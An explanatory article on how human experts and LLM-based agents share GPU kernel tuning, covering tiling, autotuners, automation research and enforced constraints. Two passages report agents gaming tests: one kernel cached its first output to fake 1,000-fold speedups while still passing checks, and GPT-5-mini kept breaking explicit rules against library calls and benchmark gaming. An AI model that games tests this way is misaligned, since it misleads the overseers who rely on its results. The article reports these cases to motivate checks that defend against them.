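# Dividing the work between human experts and automated tuning agents: constraints, reasons and checks in GPU kernel optimisation

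## What a tuning agent does and why experts want a say in it

GPU kernel optimisation makes small programs run faster on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models. Each program, called a *kernel*, carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A few kernels take up most of the GPU's time. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) puts matrix multiplications alone at 60 to 80% of GPU time in large transformer models, the design behind today's language models. Faster kernels give the same answers using less time and electricity, so companies pay specialists to write them.

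A *tuning agent* takes over much of that job. It is a system, usually built on a language model, that proposes optimisations, implements them, measures the results and revises the code over many rounds, often without supervision. Experts who use one have to choose which decisions to keep for themselves and what they need to see before they accept its work.

### Memory and tiles

Most of the difficulty in a kernel comes from moving data. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 processors that work in parallel and 80 GB of main memory, which delivers up to 2,039 GB per second through a 40 MB on-chip cache. Each processor also has its own small *shared memory*, which the kernel fills and empties explicitly, and each thread (one of the many parallel strands of a running kernel) has a few private registers. Each level of memory, from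 main memory to registers, is faster and smaller than the one before.

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it fetches data from main memory. For the older V100, NVIDIA lists a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a main memory bandwidth of roughly 900 GB per second, so the chip can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A kernel that does fewer operations per byte is *memory limited*, and its arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

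Multiplying two matrices, A and B, shows how a kernel can waste this traffic and how to avoid it. Suppose each matrix is 4×4. The result has 16 entries, and computing each one requires a row of A and a column of B, or 8 numbers. If 16 threads each compute one entry and fetch their own data, they make 128 reads from main memory. A and B together hold only 32 numbers, so each number is read four times.

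If we cut the matrices into 2×2 blocks, or *tiles*, four threads can work together on each tile of the result. They load a tile of A and a tile of B into shared memory, 8 numbers in all, multiply the two tiles, then load the next pair and add its product to the result. This takes 16 reads from main memory per result tile and 64 in total, half as many as before. In general, for square matrices of width N and tiles of width T, the threads read each number from main memory N/T times instead of N times. NVIDIA's early *CUDA Programming Guide* gives the same count for its own example.

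The contrast is smaller on real chips, because their caches catch some of the repeated reads. But as AMD's *Tiling and reuse* explains, growing matrices exceed the caches' capacity, and the reads go to main memory again. In NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*, a simple multiplication on a V100 reaches an effective bandwidth (roughly, the data a kernel reads and writes per second) of 119.9 GB/s. Keeping a tile of A in shared memory raises this to 144.4 GB/s, and doing the same for B raises it to 195.5 GB/s. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to the tiles avoiding redundant transfers.

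Bigger tiles reduce memory traffic further, up to a point. Shared memory is small, and a few large tiles may leave some processors idle, so the best *tile size* depends on the matrices and the chip. The programmer also has to choose the order of the loops, where to store each piece of data and how to divide the work among threads. Together these choices make up the *schedule*, which determines how a computation runs but not what it computes. Hall, Oancea and colleagues (2024), in *Scheduling Languages*, credit Halide, a language for a specialised domain, with popularising the idea of writing the two separately, so that someone who knows the problem writes a short specification and someone who knows compilers writes the schedule. Changing the schedule should not change the result, apart from small rounding differences.

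### By hand, by autotuner, by agent

The oldest way to find a good schedule is for an expert to reason about the hardware, write a version and measure it with a *profiler*, a tool that reads the chip's counters for events such as memory traffic and stalled cycles. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes leading experts spending weeks or even months on this, and the work has to be redone as hardware changes. FlashAttention, a family of kernels for the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other, has needed a substantial redesign for successive GPU generations.

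An *autotuner* replaces part of the reasoning with measurement. Hall and colleagues write that as compiler researchers' models of cache behaviour grew more complex in the 1990s, the simpler idea of running the code on the machine to see how it performed took hold. ATLAS, a generator of linear algebra libraries, made the approach popular. A compiler project of the same period searched a fixed set of tile sizes and unroll factors (how many passes of a loop to write out in a row) for matrix multiplication. Everyday tools still use this approach. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists eight tile shapes in cuBLAS, the company's matrix library, from 64×64 to 256×128. A built-in rule of thumb normally picks one, but some AI frameworks can instead time all the available implementations before training starts and keep the fastest.

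An expert keeps control of an autotuner with little effort, because a person wrote the list of options it searches. In Orio, one of the early tools that Hall and colleagues describe, the user gives a range of unroll factors for each of three loops and adds a condition that excludes combinations needing more registers than are available. The search is limited to that space, so it cannot find any option the user did not think to include.

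A tuning agent does not need such a list, because it rewrites the program itself. Chen and colleagues asked Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to write a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a relative of attention that needs less computation. The kernel had to be at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one, which took 125.1 microseconds, and the agent had to write it without seeing the existing code. It started with a version in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels, that took 302 microseconds. It estimated that Triton could not get below about 146, switched to lower-level CUDA code, and reached 165 after 1.3 hours. Further work brought the time down only to 153.8. At 4.2 hours the agent moved the core of the computation to a newer type of matrix unit on the chip. The first version of that design was much slower, at 235 microseconds, but two hours later it overtook the reference, and the run ended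 after 8.9 hours at about 96 microseconds. An autotuner working through tile sizes could not have achieved this, since most of the gain came from changing the design rather than its settings.

### One round of the agent's work

Jaber and Jaber's system, also called AutoKernel, is a convenient example because its loop is simple. Before the loop starts, the system profiles a whole AI model to find which kernels are worth optimising. Making a kernel 1.5 times as fast makes the whole model 1.25 times as fast if that kernel takes 60% of the running time, but less than 2% faster if it takes 5%.

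Then the rounds begin. The agent looks at the current best version, the history of earlier attempts and an estimate of how far the kernel is from the hardware's limit. It proposes a change, say a wider tile, and writes it into the one file it may edit. The *harness*, meaning the tools and rules around the agent, compiles the candidate and tests it in five stages:

- a quick run on a small input;
- a sweep over eight to ten matrix shapes and three number formats;
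- inputs chosen to provoke rounding trouble;
- three identical runs, which must agree to the last bit;
- awkward sizes such as 1023, where tiles do not fit evenly.

The harness times a candidate kernel only if it passes every stage. The candidate becomes the new best version if its throughput is more than 1% higher than the current best. If it fails a stage or falls short of that gain, the harness restores the old file. The harness logs every attempt, and then the next round starts. A round takes about 90 seconds, split about evenly between testing, timing, and the agent's thinking and writing, so an overnight run completes 300 to 400 rounds. After five rejections in a row, or two hours, the system moves on to another kernel.

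Testing candidates before timing them matters because many are wrong. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which 30 to 55% of the CUDA candidates that language models evolved were incorrect.

This loop uses human knowledge even when no person takes part in it. Jaber and Jaber's agent reads a 909-line instruction document, which starts with instructions to try tile sizes in powers of two, for an expected gain of 10 to 50%. Other teams split the round among several agents. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues at Intellifusion, a company in Shenzhen, used a planning agent to read the profile and suggest directions, several coding agents to try them in parallel, and another agent to merge the best results.

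The Gated DeltaNet run shows a weakness in the keep-or-reject rule. The decisive design change made the kernel slower at first, so AutoKernel's rule would have rejected that version, and the agent would have needed some other reason to return to the idea.

### Where people step in

Luo and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Nobody on their team reviewed or edited kernel code, but people still redirected the search when it got stuck. The agents kept making small adjustments after progress had stopped, abandoned useful changes that they blamed for unrelated bugs, and missed published examples that would have helped. These observations come from one campaign, with no matched run without human intervention, so they show where people stepped in but not how much it helped.

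The same team had a more alarming reason to want a say. Some early kernels showed speedups of more than 1,000 times. The test program reused the same input data in every repetition, and the agent had written a kernel that stored its first result and returned it on each later call. The kernel still passed every correctness check. The team then banned this trick and other shortcuts that work only under test conditions in every agent's opening instructions.

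The expert's job then shifts from writing kernels to directing and checking the agents' work. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) includes a table of who did what in one such project. People chose the objective (average running time over all input shapes), built the evaluators and profiling scripts, picked reference code and set the policy for *promotion*, the decision to replace the current best kernel with a candidate. The agents adapted kernels, produced families of candidates and refined the promising ones.

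User-interface researchers use the term *mixed initiative* for arrangements in which either the person or the software may take the next step, ask a question or redirect the work. The idea took its modern form in the 1990s, during an argument over whether software should act on its users' behalf. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended interfaces in which people see and control each action directly, while Pattie Maes, of MIT, favoured software agents that people could delegate to. In a 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email, guessed whether it called for a meeting and could offer to open the calendar, acting only when the expected benefits outweighed the expected drawbacks. Kernel agents vary a great deal in how they share initiative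 with people. Chen and colleagues prompted their agent not to ask questions, whereas Oliaro and colleagues had a person put short questions to the agent when it stalled or announced that it had finished.

*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) whose first version appeared in January 2026, gives the clearest early statement of what such a partnership needs for kernels. Agents should give interpretable reasons for optimisation decisions such as tiling, so that an expert can judge the decision itself as well as the resulting speed. People should set the high-level constraints while agents carry out the detailed work. These two requirements depend on each other. Experts have little basis for deciding which constraint to tighten or drop unless they know the agent's reasons, and if they set no constraints, they see those reasons only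 after the agent has made its choice.

A later revision of the survey describes this as a two-way relationship. People guide the agents through objectives and constraints, which leaves the second requirement largely unchanged. In return, developers learn from what the agents discover, which Yu and colleagues call "human-from-the-loop learning". The revised passage no longer explicitly mentions interpretable reasons, but I don't read this as dropping them, because developers can't learn much from a fast kernel without an explanation of why it is fast. Both versions propose directions for research, and the survey offers no experiment showing that either arrangement produces better kernels.

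An expert who writes the test rules can shut out the stored-answer trick, and one who understands why a tile size works can reuse the idea on the next chip. But more control takes more of the expert's time, and nobody can read 40 candidates an hour. It may also lead to slower kernels, since a rule based on last year's hardware may exclude this year's best kernel. The evidence on whether more expert control helps is mixed. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), design guidance from experts raised the performance score of five models from 1.46 to 1.95. Yet Chen and colleagues' agent, with only a goal and a few constraints, beat open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operations. The benefits and drawbacks of more control probably depend on the decision, since letting an agent choose a tile size is very different from letting it define a correct answer.

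## Deciding which decisions to hand over

A tuning project involves at least nine decisions. Before the search starts, someone has to choose the objective, the workloads (the inputs on which to time the kernel), the numerical tolerance, the files the agent may edit and the reference code it can learn from. During the search, someone chooses the direction to explore, the algorithm and the tile sizes. At the end, someone decides whether to promote the kernel.

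Whether to hand over a decision depends partly on how often it comes up and whether a measurement would reveal a bad choice. Tile sizes have to be chosen hundreds of times, and timing the kernel reveals a bad choice within seconds. The team sets the objective only once, and timing the kernel can't show that they are measuring the wrong thing.

### Defining a good kernel

"Faster" can mean several things when a kernel runs on inputs of many sizes. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* describes a Baidu team's work for a 2026 contest on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The contest averaged a kernel's per-workload speedups, but the team mainly aimed to reduce average running time.

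Average speedup and average running time can favour different kernels. Suppose two workloads take 10 ms and 1 ms before tuning. Version A speeds up only the long one, to 5 ms, and version B speeds up only the short one, to 0.25 ms. B has the higher average speedup, 2.5 against 1.5, but A has the lower average running time, 3 ms against about 5.1 ms. An agent can optimise for either measure, but choosing between them requires knowing which delays bother users, and that information is rarely in the code.

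The choice of workloads can change the result just as much. One operation in the contest picks the 2,048 most relevant tokens (word fragments) of a text, so that the model can ignore the rest. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them are selected and none needs scoring. Luo and colleagues produced a kernel for the same operation that skips the scoring in those cases. It ran 477 to 5,366 times as fast as a plain version in PyTorch, a common AI framework, on workloads where all the texts were that short, and 107 to 756 times as fast on the others. The short cases made up 69 of the 128 workloads, so a company whose users mostly send long documents should expect a much smaller speedup than the headline average. Agents can do part of this job, and Baidu instructed its agents to sort the contest's workload file into size ranges, but an expert should decide what goes into the file.

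The numerical tolerance is how far a kernel's output may differ from the reference output. *MaxKernel* (2026) describes a Google system that writes kernels for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Wang, Cai and colleagues accept an output value if its error is at most *a* + *r*·|*y*|, where *y* is the reference value, *a* the absolute tolerance and *r* the relative tolerance. For most tasks both tolerances are 0.01, so a reference value of 2 allows an error of 0.03. For three of their 50 tasks both are 0.1, so the same value allows an error of 0.3.

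Tolerance also affects which algorithms are possible. The contest required the token-picking kernel to match the reference's choices exactly, so Luo and colleagues' kernel computed its scores in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic instead of using the GPU's faster matrix units. Baidu's kernel used the matrix units on 8-bit inputs. It passed a three-trial check, but when the team reran one workload 200 times, three trials gave wrong results. An agent optimising for speed could easily improve its score by loosening the tolerance if it were allowed to, so the expert should set the tolerance, ideally after asking the people who run the model how much error is acceptable.

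Much the same applies to the files the agent may edit. Luo and colleagues let their agents change only the kernel, and kept the benchmark, data, configuration and reference implementation fixed. A small drawback is that an agent that finds a real bug in a test has to report it and wait.

### Running the search

Choosing reference code is a task well suited to sharing between experts and agents. An expert knows which existing kernels are good and whether their licences allow reuse, while an agent can read far more code than any person. Baidu's team collected examples from several libraries and directed web searches to fill the gaps. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, kept hand-tuned kernels out of the documents their agents could consult, because they wanted to know what the agents would discover without them. That restriction makes sense for an experiment, but a company that only wants a fast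 kernel has little reason to copy it.

The evidence on algorithms doesn't clearly favour either experts or agents. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic searches with hand-tuned kernels on eight operations. Their best search achieved a geometric mean speedup of 2.69 times over the standard compiler, compared with 2.43 for the hand-tuned kernels, but results on individual operations differed much more. On paged attention, which reads its stored data from scattered blocks of memory, the search reached 6.74 and the experts 2.41. On ragged paged attention, which also handles requests of unequal length, the experts reached 4.65 and the search 1.42. Since nobody knows beforehand which will do better on a given operation, it seems sensible to let the agent try new designs and test them against the expert's version.

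Choosing the next direction is harder to share, because an agent makes this choice in every round and an overnight run has hundreds of rounds. The expert can still shape the search through its settings. Wang and colleagues tested several methods, including *beam search*, which keeps the three best candidates at each step and drops the rest. Beam search gave each branch two iterations, while independent parallel runs had five. On one attention variant, beam search reached a speedup of 1.07 and the parallel runs reached 3.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that early pruning sometimes penalises bold changes that need several steps to work. Whoever sets the number of iterations therefore also decides how long the search allows for improving ideas like the Gated DeltaNet redesign, which was at first slower than the version it replaced.

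Tile sizes are the easiest decision to hand over. A tile width of 16 cut the running time of Baidu's scoring kernel on medium-sized workloads from 6.8 to 4.9 microseconds. A width of 32 made it slower, because the work in each block of threads grew faster than the number of blocks fell. An expert could have argued plausibly for either outcome, and a few measurements settled the question. Reddi, Hong and colleagues (2026) used grid search, which tries every combination from a list, to tune block sizes even for the hand-optimised reference kernels in *JAXBench*, the benchmark that supplied Wang and colleagues' tasks.

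Deciding whether to promote a candidate kernel takes both software and a person. Software can reject wrong or slow candidates more consistently than a tired engineer can. A person has to judge whether a trade-off is acceptable, or write a rule for the software to apply. When Baidu's team adopted a new design for one operation, the average time fell from 0.185 to 0.052 ms, but only 90 of the 100 workloads improved. A rule requiring every workload to improve would have rejected a kernel that was more than three times as fast on average.

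### Four stages of automation

Human-factors researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before kernel agents existed. An influential 1978 scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation in a single series of levels. Near the bottom, the machine offers a person several options. Further up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action, and at the top it acts alone. A single rank poorly describes a system that does some jobs alone and leaves others to people.

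In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four stages of work separately. In a kernel project they look like this:

- *Gathering information*: running the profiler, timing candidates and collecting the results of earlier attempts.
- *Analysing it*: working out, for example, that memory traffic limits the kernel.
- *Deciding*: choosing the next change, or choosing whether to promote a candidate.
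- *Acting*: writing the code, compiling it and installing the winner.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. A team might automate profiling and coding completely while a person makes every decision in between.

People tend to cope worse with an automation failure when the degree of automation (DOA) is higher. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch of 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. People with more automation did better and reported less workload while it worked, but when it failed, they did worse and had a weaker grasp of what the system was doing.

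The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average of 0.51 across 16 studies) but worse performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). The contrast was sharper in the six studies where automation crossed from analysing information to choosing actions, with averages of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Six studies is a small sample, and most participants in the full set were students, so these figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

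*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction on expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and found no support for it. Operators with more automation handled failures no worse, and one measure of their awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in the experiment was a plant valve, while the automation kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and consider the question open.

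The objection about the valve also applies to kernels. The problem arises when the agent is stuck or wrong and an engineer has to take over a design that nobody on the team chose. A crash that the agent repairs is different, because the automation is still working. Kernel teams have an advantage over pilots because they can usually restore the old kernel and take a week to study the new one. They can't do this if the old kernel doesn't run on the new chip.

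### Three ways to divide the work

Google's MaxKernel has an interactive mode that keeps the user most involved. It assigns each phase to a specialised agent and stops when that agent finishes. One agent writes an optimisation plan, another turns it into code in Pallas, a language for TPU kernels, and others test the kernel, tune its tile sizes and profile it. At each stop the user can read the plan or draft, give feedback, correct it by hand and choose which agent runs next. The plan includes the tiling strategy and performance targets, so the user can object to a tiling before an agent writes any code.

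Stopping for an expert to review each step takes time. One automatic MaxKernel run has five iterations of six steps, and the best-scoring search used five runs per kernel. Reviewing every step of that search would mean 150 stops per kernel, or 25 hours at ten minutes each. Wang and colleagues recommend the interactive mode for complex kernels that need expert intuition, and the automatic loop for well-defined tasks.

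Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the stops produce better kernels. Their benchmark compares four methods, none of which involves a person: the best of 100 single attempts, one automatic loop, five loops in parallel, and beam search. Only the parallel and beam searches are compared with hand-tuned kernels. They also report results on kernels from recent open models, but don't say which mode produced them. One is an attention kernel whose running time fell about 9%, from 3.127 ms for a human-written version to 2.856 ms. The same result appears in Google's forum post *MaxKernel*, which presents the system as an interactive tool and attributes the figure to internal use. According to the post, the test ran on a TPU v5p, while Wang and colleagues write that all their evaluations ran on a v6e, so their table probably reuses the internal result. This may be the only published speed figure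 from the interactive mode, but it covers one kernel, and Google doesn't report a matching automatic run or the engineers' hours.

Baidu's team had people set the rules for the process instead of carrying out each step. In each round, the agents wrote a few candidates based on one idea. The harness compared them with the current best on a few representative workloads, profiled the promising ones and ran the winner on the full set. Each round ended by archiving the candidate, promoting it with human approval, or rejecting it and restoring the old version.

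The team's table of contributions lists work for agents even in the areas that people controlled, such as summarising trade-offs and proposing experiments under objective and metrics. The team also had agents review and debate one another's ideas, but treated the output only as proposals. The kernels developed with this human guidance beat the team's fully automatic ones on all five operations, though the two workflows also differed in other ways.

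Intellifusion's team kept the fewest decisions. They defined the workflow and test rules, supplied key references and redirected stalled searches, but left the planning, coding and code review to agents. Luo and colleagues conclude that limited domain knowledge can be enough to spot a promising direction, which would mean more people could supervise such a project. Although the team didn't read the code, one of their kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as the contest's baseline in the official evaluation, where the best entry in the track for human-assisted agents reached 1.68.

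| Stage | MaxKernel, interactive mode | Baidu | Intellifusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Agents profile and test when the user calls them | Agents run evaluators and profiling scripts that people built | Agents profile and benchmark under rules that people set |
| Analysing it | Agents identify bottlenecks; the user can check their findings | Agents interpret profiles; people design the records and scripts | Agents identify bottlenecks |
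| Deciding | The user approves plans and picks the next phase | Agents choose within a round; people steer stalled searches and approve promotion | Agents plan and merge; people redirect stalled searches |
| Acting | Agents write code; the user may edit it | Agents write code | Agents write code; people never edit it |

If the lumberjack effect holds for kernels, Intellifusion's team would have the most trouble taking over by hand, and a MaxKernel user would have the least. No published experiment has tested this. Contest entries were judged on speed and correctness on a fixed set of inputs, so the results couldn't show what happens when someone has to repair the winning kernel six months later.

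### An allocation for one project

A hypothetical company has an assistant that answers questions about legal documents. Most requests are short, but a few run past 100,000 tokens and cause most of the complaints about speed. One engineer who knows GPUs well can spend six hours a week on a new attention kernel. The agent works every night and completes about 300 rounds. The old kernel stays available as a fallback.

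Six hours is too little time to stop after every phase, as MaxKernel does. But the engineer will have to maintain the result, and so has good reason to understand more of it than Intellifusion's team needed to. The allocation below therefore stays close to Baidu's but adds a check on algorithm changes.

| Decision | Who decides | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Engineer | Lowest average time, weighted by real traffic; no length range may become more than 2% slower | An average alone could hide a slowdown on the long requests that cause complaints |
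| Workloads | Engineer, after the agent groups the logs by length | 40 cases, ten of them above 100,000 tokens | The agent sorts logs quickly, but only the engineer knows that a customer with longer files joins next month |
| Numerical tolerance | Engineer | 0.01 absolute and 0.01 relative, fixed before the first run | A looser limit would let the agent buy speed with less accurate arithmetic |
| Editable files | Engineer | The kernel file only; the agent reports suspected bugs in the tests | An agent with access to the tests could raise its score without a faster kernel |
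| Reference code | Both | The engineer supplies three kernels; the agent may find others and lists what it used | The engineer knows which licences the company accepts, and the agent can search more code |
| Search direction | Agent, until 50 rounds pass without a gain; then the engineer | The agent leaves a one-page summary each morning | Nobody can review 300 proposals a night |
| Algorithm | Agent proposes, engineer approves | The agent may spend one night on a new design before it needs approval | New designs are rare enough to review, and the engineer will have to repair the one that wins |
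| Tile sizes | Agent, using an autotuner | Any size that fits in shared memory | Measurements settle the choice cheaply, and the best size may differ between short and long requests |
| Promotion | Software rejects failures; the engineer approves the finalist | One finalist a week, after 200 correctness trials on each workload | Three trials can miss a rare error, and no test shows whether the engineer can maintain the code |

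## Writing constraints the agent has to obey

The engineer at the legal-documents company now has a table of decisions, but nothing yet makes the agent follow it. The engineer could paste the table into the agent's instructions, or build parts of it into the software so that a candidate that breaks a rule never becomes the new kernel.

A *hard constraint* is a limit that software enforces by rejecting every candidate that breaks it. A *soft constraint* is a preference that shifts the search but that measurements can override. An instruction in a prompt is weaker than a hard constraint because nothing rejects candidates that violate it. It is also less predictable than a soft constraint defined by a formula, because nobody knows how much it will influence the model.

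### Instructions and enforced rules

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how well an agent follows written constraints. They gave agents 59 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which a model replaces a PyTorch program with a faster kernel. They wanted the agent to write its own kernels, but in one set-up GPT-5-mini submitted 345 attempts that only called PyTorch's existing library. An explicit instruction against this cut the number to 51.

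The new prompt also told the agent not to game the benchmark, for example by skipping part of the calculation. In the same set-up, gaming attempts rose from 50 to 95. In three others, they went from 9 to 1, 3 to 11 and 35 to 19. Each set-up ran only once with each prompt, so some of these changes may be chance. GPT-5-mini was a cheap model in 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably. Still, 51 violations are too many for a rule meant to have no exceptions.

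The rule that an agent must write its own kernel instead of calling a library is easy to enforce in software. A profiler lists every kernel that ran, and library kernels have recognisable names. Hari and colleagues wrote a detector that flags an attempt if all its kernels come from a library. They applied it after the experiment to clean up the results, but a harness could use the same check to reject candidates during a run.

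Here are some of the engineer's intentions after the same treatment:

| Intention | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tests alone | The agent can write to one file | File permissions |
| Fit on the chip | Each block of threads stays within the chip's register and shared-memory limits | The compiler or the search software |
| Cover the matrix exactly | The tile height divides the matrix height | An assertion in the schedule |
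| Write a new kernel | At least one kernel in the profile is not from a known library | A check on the profiler's log |
| Try tile widths near 64 first | Widths near 64 get a higher starting weight | The search formula |

The first four are hard constraints and the last is soft.

Some intentions can't be written as constraints. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) gives manufacturability and safety as examples of what experts judge well but find hard to encode. For kernels, one example is whether the engineer could repair the code in six months. A line limit wouldn't capture this, since a short kernel can be incomprehensible. It is better to leave that judgement to a person at promotion than to enforce a bad substitute.

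### Fixing part of a schedule

*Scheduling languages* let an expert write a kernel's optimisations as a program separate from the calculation. That program can include a rule such as "keep this loop order but choose your own tile sizes", which file permissions can't express.

Hall and colleagues illustrate the separation with a blur filter in Halide. Each output pixel is the sum of a 3×3 square of input pixels. The algorithm consists of two short definitions that don't specify the order of the work. The first adds three horizontally adjacent pixels, and the second adds three vertically adjacent sums.

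The schedule determines when to compute the horizontal sums and which to store, and there are several reasonable choices. The program could compute all the sums first, but then it has to store a whole intermediate image. It could compute each sum only when an output pixel needs it, but three output pixels use each sum, so it would compute each one three times. The schedule in the example splits the output into 4×4 tiles, works down each tile row by row, and keeps recent sums for the next row.

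Halide's definitions have no side effects, so the compiler can tile and reorder these loops without changing what they compute. An agent that may edit only the schedule can therefore make the blur slow but can't change its result. This constraint is strong and takes very little effort to impose, but it also stops the agent from finding a better algorithm.

The expert can further restrict the agent by fixing parts of the schedule. CHiLL, a compiler tool, takes a script of steps such as reordering loops, tiling a loop or copying a block of data into a buffer. The expert can write these steps and leave the tile sizes as named parameters for a tuner to set.

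Giving an automated tuner fewer choices can make its search much faster. Halide's early autotuner needed hours to days to find the best schedule for long chains of image operations. PolyMage, a later system, used a fixed procedure to decide which operations to merge. It searched only three threshold values and seven tile sizes per dimension, or 147 combinations for a program tiled in two dimensions. Hall and colleagues report that it took up to an hour to find near-optimal schedules, which performed competitively with expert code.

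### From 2.7 million combinations to 5,292

Intel engineers gave a detailed example of this kind of narrowing at a compiler meeting in April 2026. In *Auto-tuning MLIR schedules for Intel GPUs*, Karna and Morel (2026) used MLIR, a framework for building compilers, to tune a multiplication of matrices about 4,000 wide on an Intel Arc B580. A schedule in their system can contain *knobs*, lines that list the allowed values of a setting, such as a tile height of 16, 32 or 64. The tuner replaces each knob with one of its allowed values and leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged.

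The example has 13 knobs. Four set the tile sizes for a *workgroup* (a group of cooperating threads) and for each thread within it. One sets the tile size along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. The other eight control how much of each matrix to load at once and how much to fetch in advance. Together, the 13 knobs allow about 2.7 million combinations.

Karna and Morel then added constraints of three kinds:

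- *Algorithmic*: the tiles must nest perfectly, so the workgroup's tile height has to divide the matrix height, and the thread's tile height has to divide the workgroup's.
- *Hardware*: the chip's matrix instruction accepts only certain shapes, such as an 8×16 block times a 16×16 block.
- *Heuristic*: a workgroup must have more than 16 threads, because fewer may leave the chip underused.

The thread count in the last rule is (workgroup height ÷ thread height) × (workgroup width ÷ thread width). Dividing a 128×128 workgroup tile into 32×32 pieces gives 4 × 4 = 16 threads, so the rule excludes this division. Dividing the same tile into 32×16 pieces gives 32 threads, which is allowed. The expert writes each rule into the schedule as an assertion, and a constraint checker discards any combination that fails one.

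Only 5,292 combinations passed, about 0.2% of the total. Testing these took about 3 hours 40 minutes, or roughly 2.5 seconds each. At that pace, testing all 2.7 million would take about 78 days, even if every one compiled.

Adaptive sampling was faster still. A genetic algorithm kept a pool of 14 settings, combined and mutated the better ones, and finished after about 120 kernel evaluations in 3 minutes. Karna and Morel warn that it can miss the best of the 5,292 combinations, which an exhaustive search would find. Neither method tests kernels outside that set, so if the best kernel on this chip has exactly 16 threads, both will miss it.

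An expert doesn't have to know every limit in advance. *BaCO* (Hellsten, Souza and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *known constraints*, which the user supplies, from *hidden constraints*, which show up only when a candidate fails, for example by running out of GPU memory. The autotuner it describes, also called BaCO, trains one model to predict a candidate's speed and another to predict whether it will work, so that it doesn't treat an impossible setting as a slow one. Across three compilers, its code ran on average 1.36 to 1.56 times as fast as code from earlier autotuners with the same small budget. So it makes sense for the expert to write the rules that come from the problem and let the tuner learn some of the chip's limits from failures.

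### Turning a rewritten kernel into a template

All of this assumes the kernel has named settings. An agent that rewrites code freely may write a tile size directly into a loop, where no rule can constrain it. Qu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage GPU Kernel Tuner Combining Semantic Refactoring and Search-Based Optimization*, address this by splitting the job between a language model and a search.

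In the first stage, the model rewrites the kernel as a template with blanks for numbers such as the size of a thread block, the unroll factor and the amount of shared memory. In the second, a search fills in the blanks. If θ stands for one set of numbers, the search looks for the θ with the shortest running time among those that satisfy

u(θ; h) ≤ r(h),

where u is the list of resources that the kernel would use on chip h, and r is the list of what the chip has. Every entry has to fit, so a setting that needs too many registers fails even if it uses hardly any shared memory. The measurements then go back to the model, which may restructure the kernel and start another round.

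Qu and colleagues compared this with Astra, a system in which several agents rewrite the code directly. They used the same language model throughout and ran the comparison on three kernels from SGLang, a program for serving language models.

| Kernel | Original time (µs) | Speedup, direct rewriting | Speedup, template and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199.15 | 2.89 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 163.76 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
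| 3 | 45.83 | 1.95 | 2.03 |

The first kernel gained about 23% over direct rewriting, and the other two gained 3 to 4%. Qu and colleagues explain that changing the numbers does little when the kernel's structure is the bottleneck. Three kernels on one older graphics card are weak evidence for a general speed advantage. But even when the gain is small, the template is useful to an expert who wants control, because each blank has a name and a range that a person can restrict.

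### μCUTLASS and when to stop

Hari and colleagues constrain the agent through the language it writes in. CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of building blocks for fast matrix kernels, has hundreds of options that are easy to combine wrongly. Their μCUTLASS is a much smaller language built on top of it, with a grammar of about 170 lines that fits in a prompt. The agent describes a kernel in 10 to 20 lines, specifying details such as the operation, number format and tile shape. A compiler checks that the chip supports the combination and that the data are properly aligned before it generates the much longer CUTLASS code. If the check fails, the compiler returns an explanation, so the agent can often fix the mistake before compiling and running the kernel. This can save time, since compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the time in one run the team analysed.

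The team tried μCUTLASS with three OpenAI models, giving each 40 attempts per task on an H100 GPU. They also tested *steering*, in which the agent uses an estimate of the hardware's limit to decide what to try next. The table shows the geometric mean speedup over PyTorch.

| Model | Ordinary code | μCUTLASS | μCUTLASS and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
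| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

The language helped all three models and helped the weakest most. Steering added nothing for GPT-5.2, and a version that forced the model through fixed phases did worse than one that described the method in the prompt. Hari and colleagues suspect that the rigid procedure held back a model that could already plan well. An expert should probably be more willing to restrict which kernels are valid than to dictate the order of a strong model's steps.

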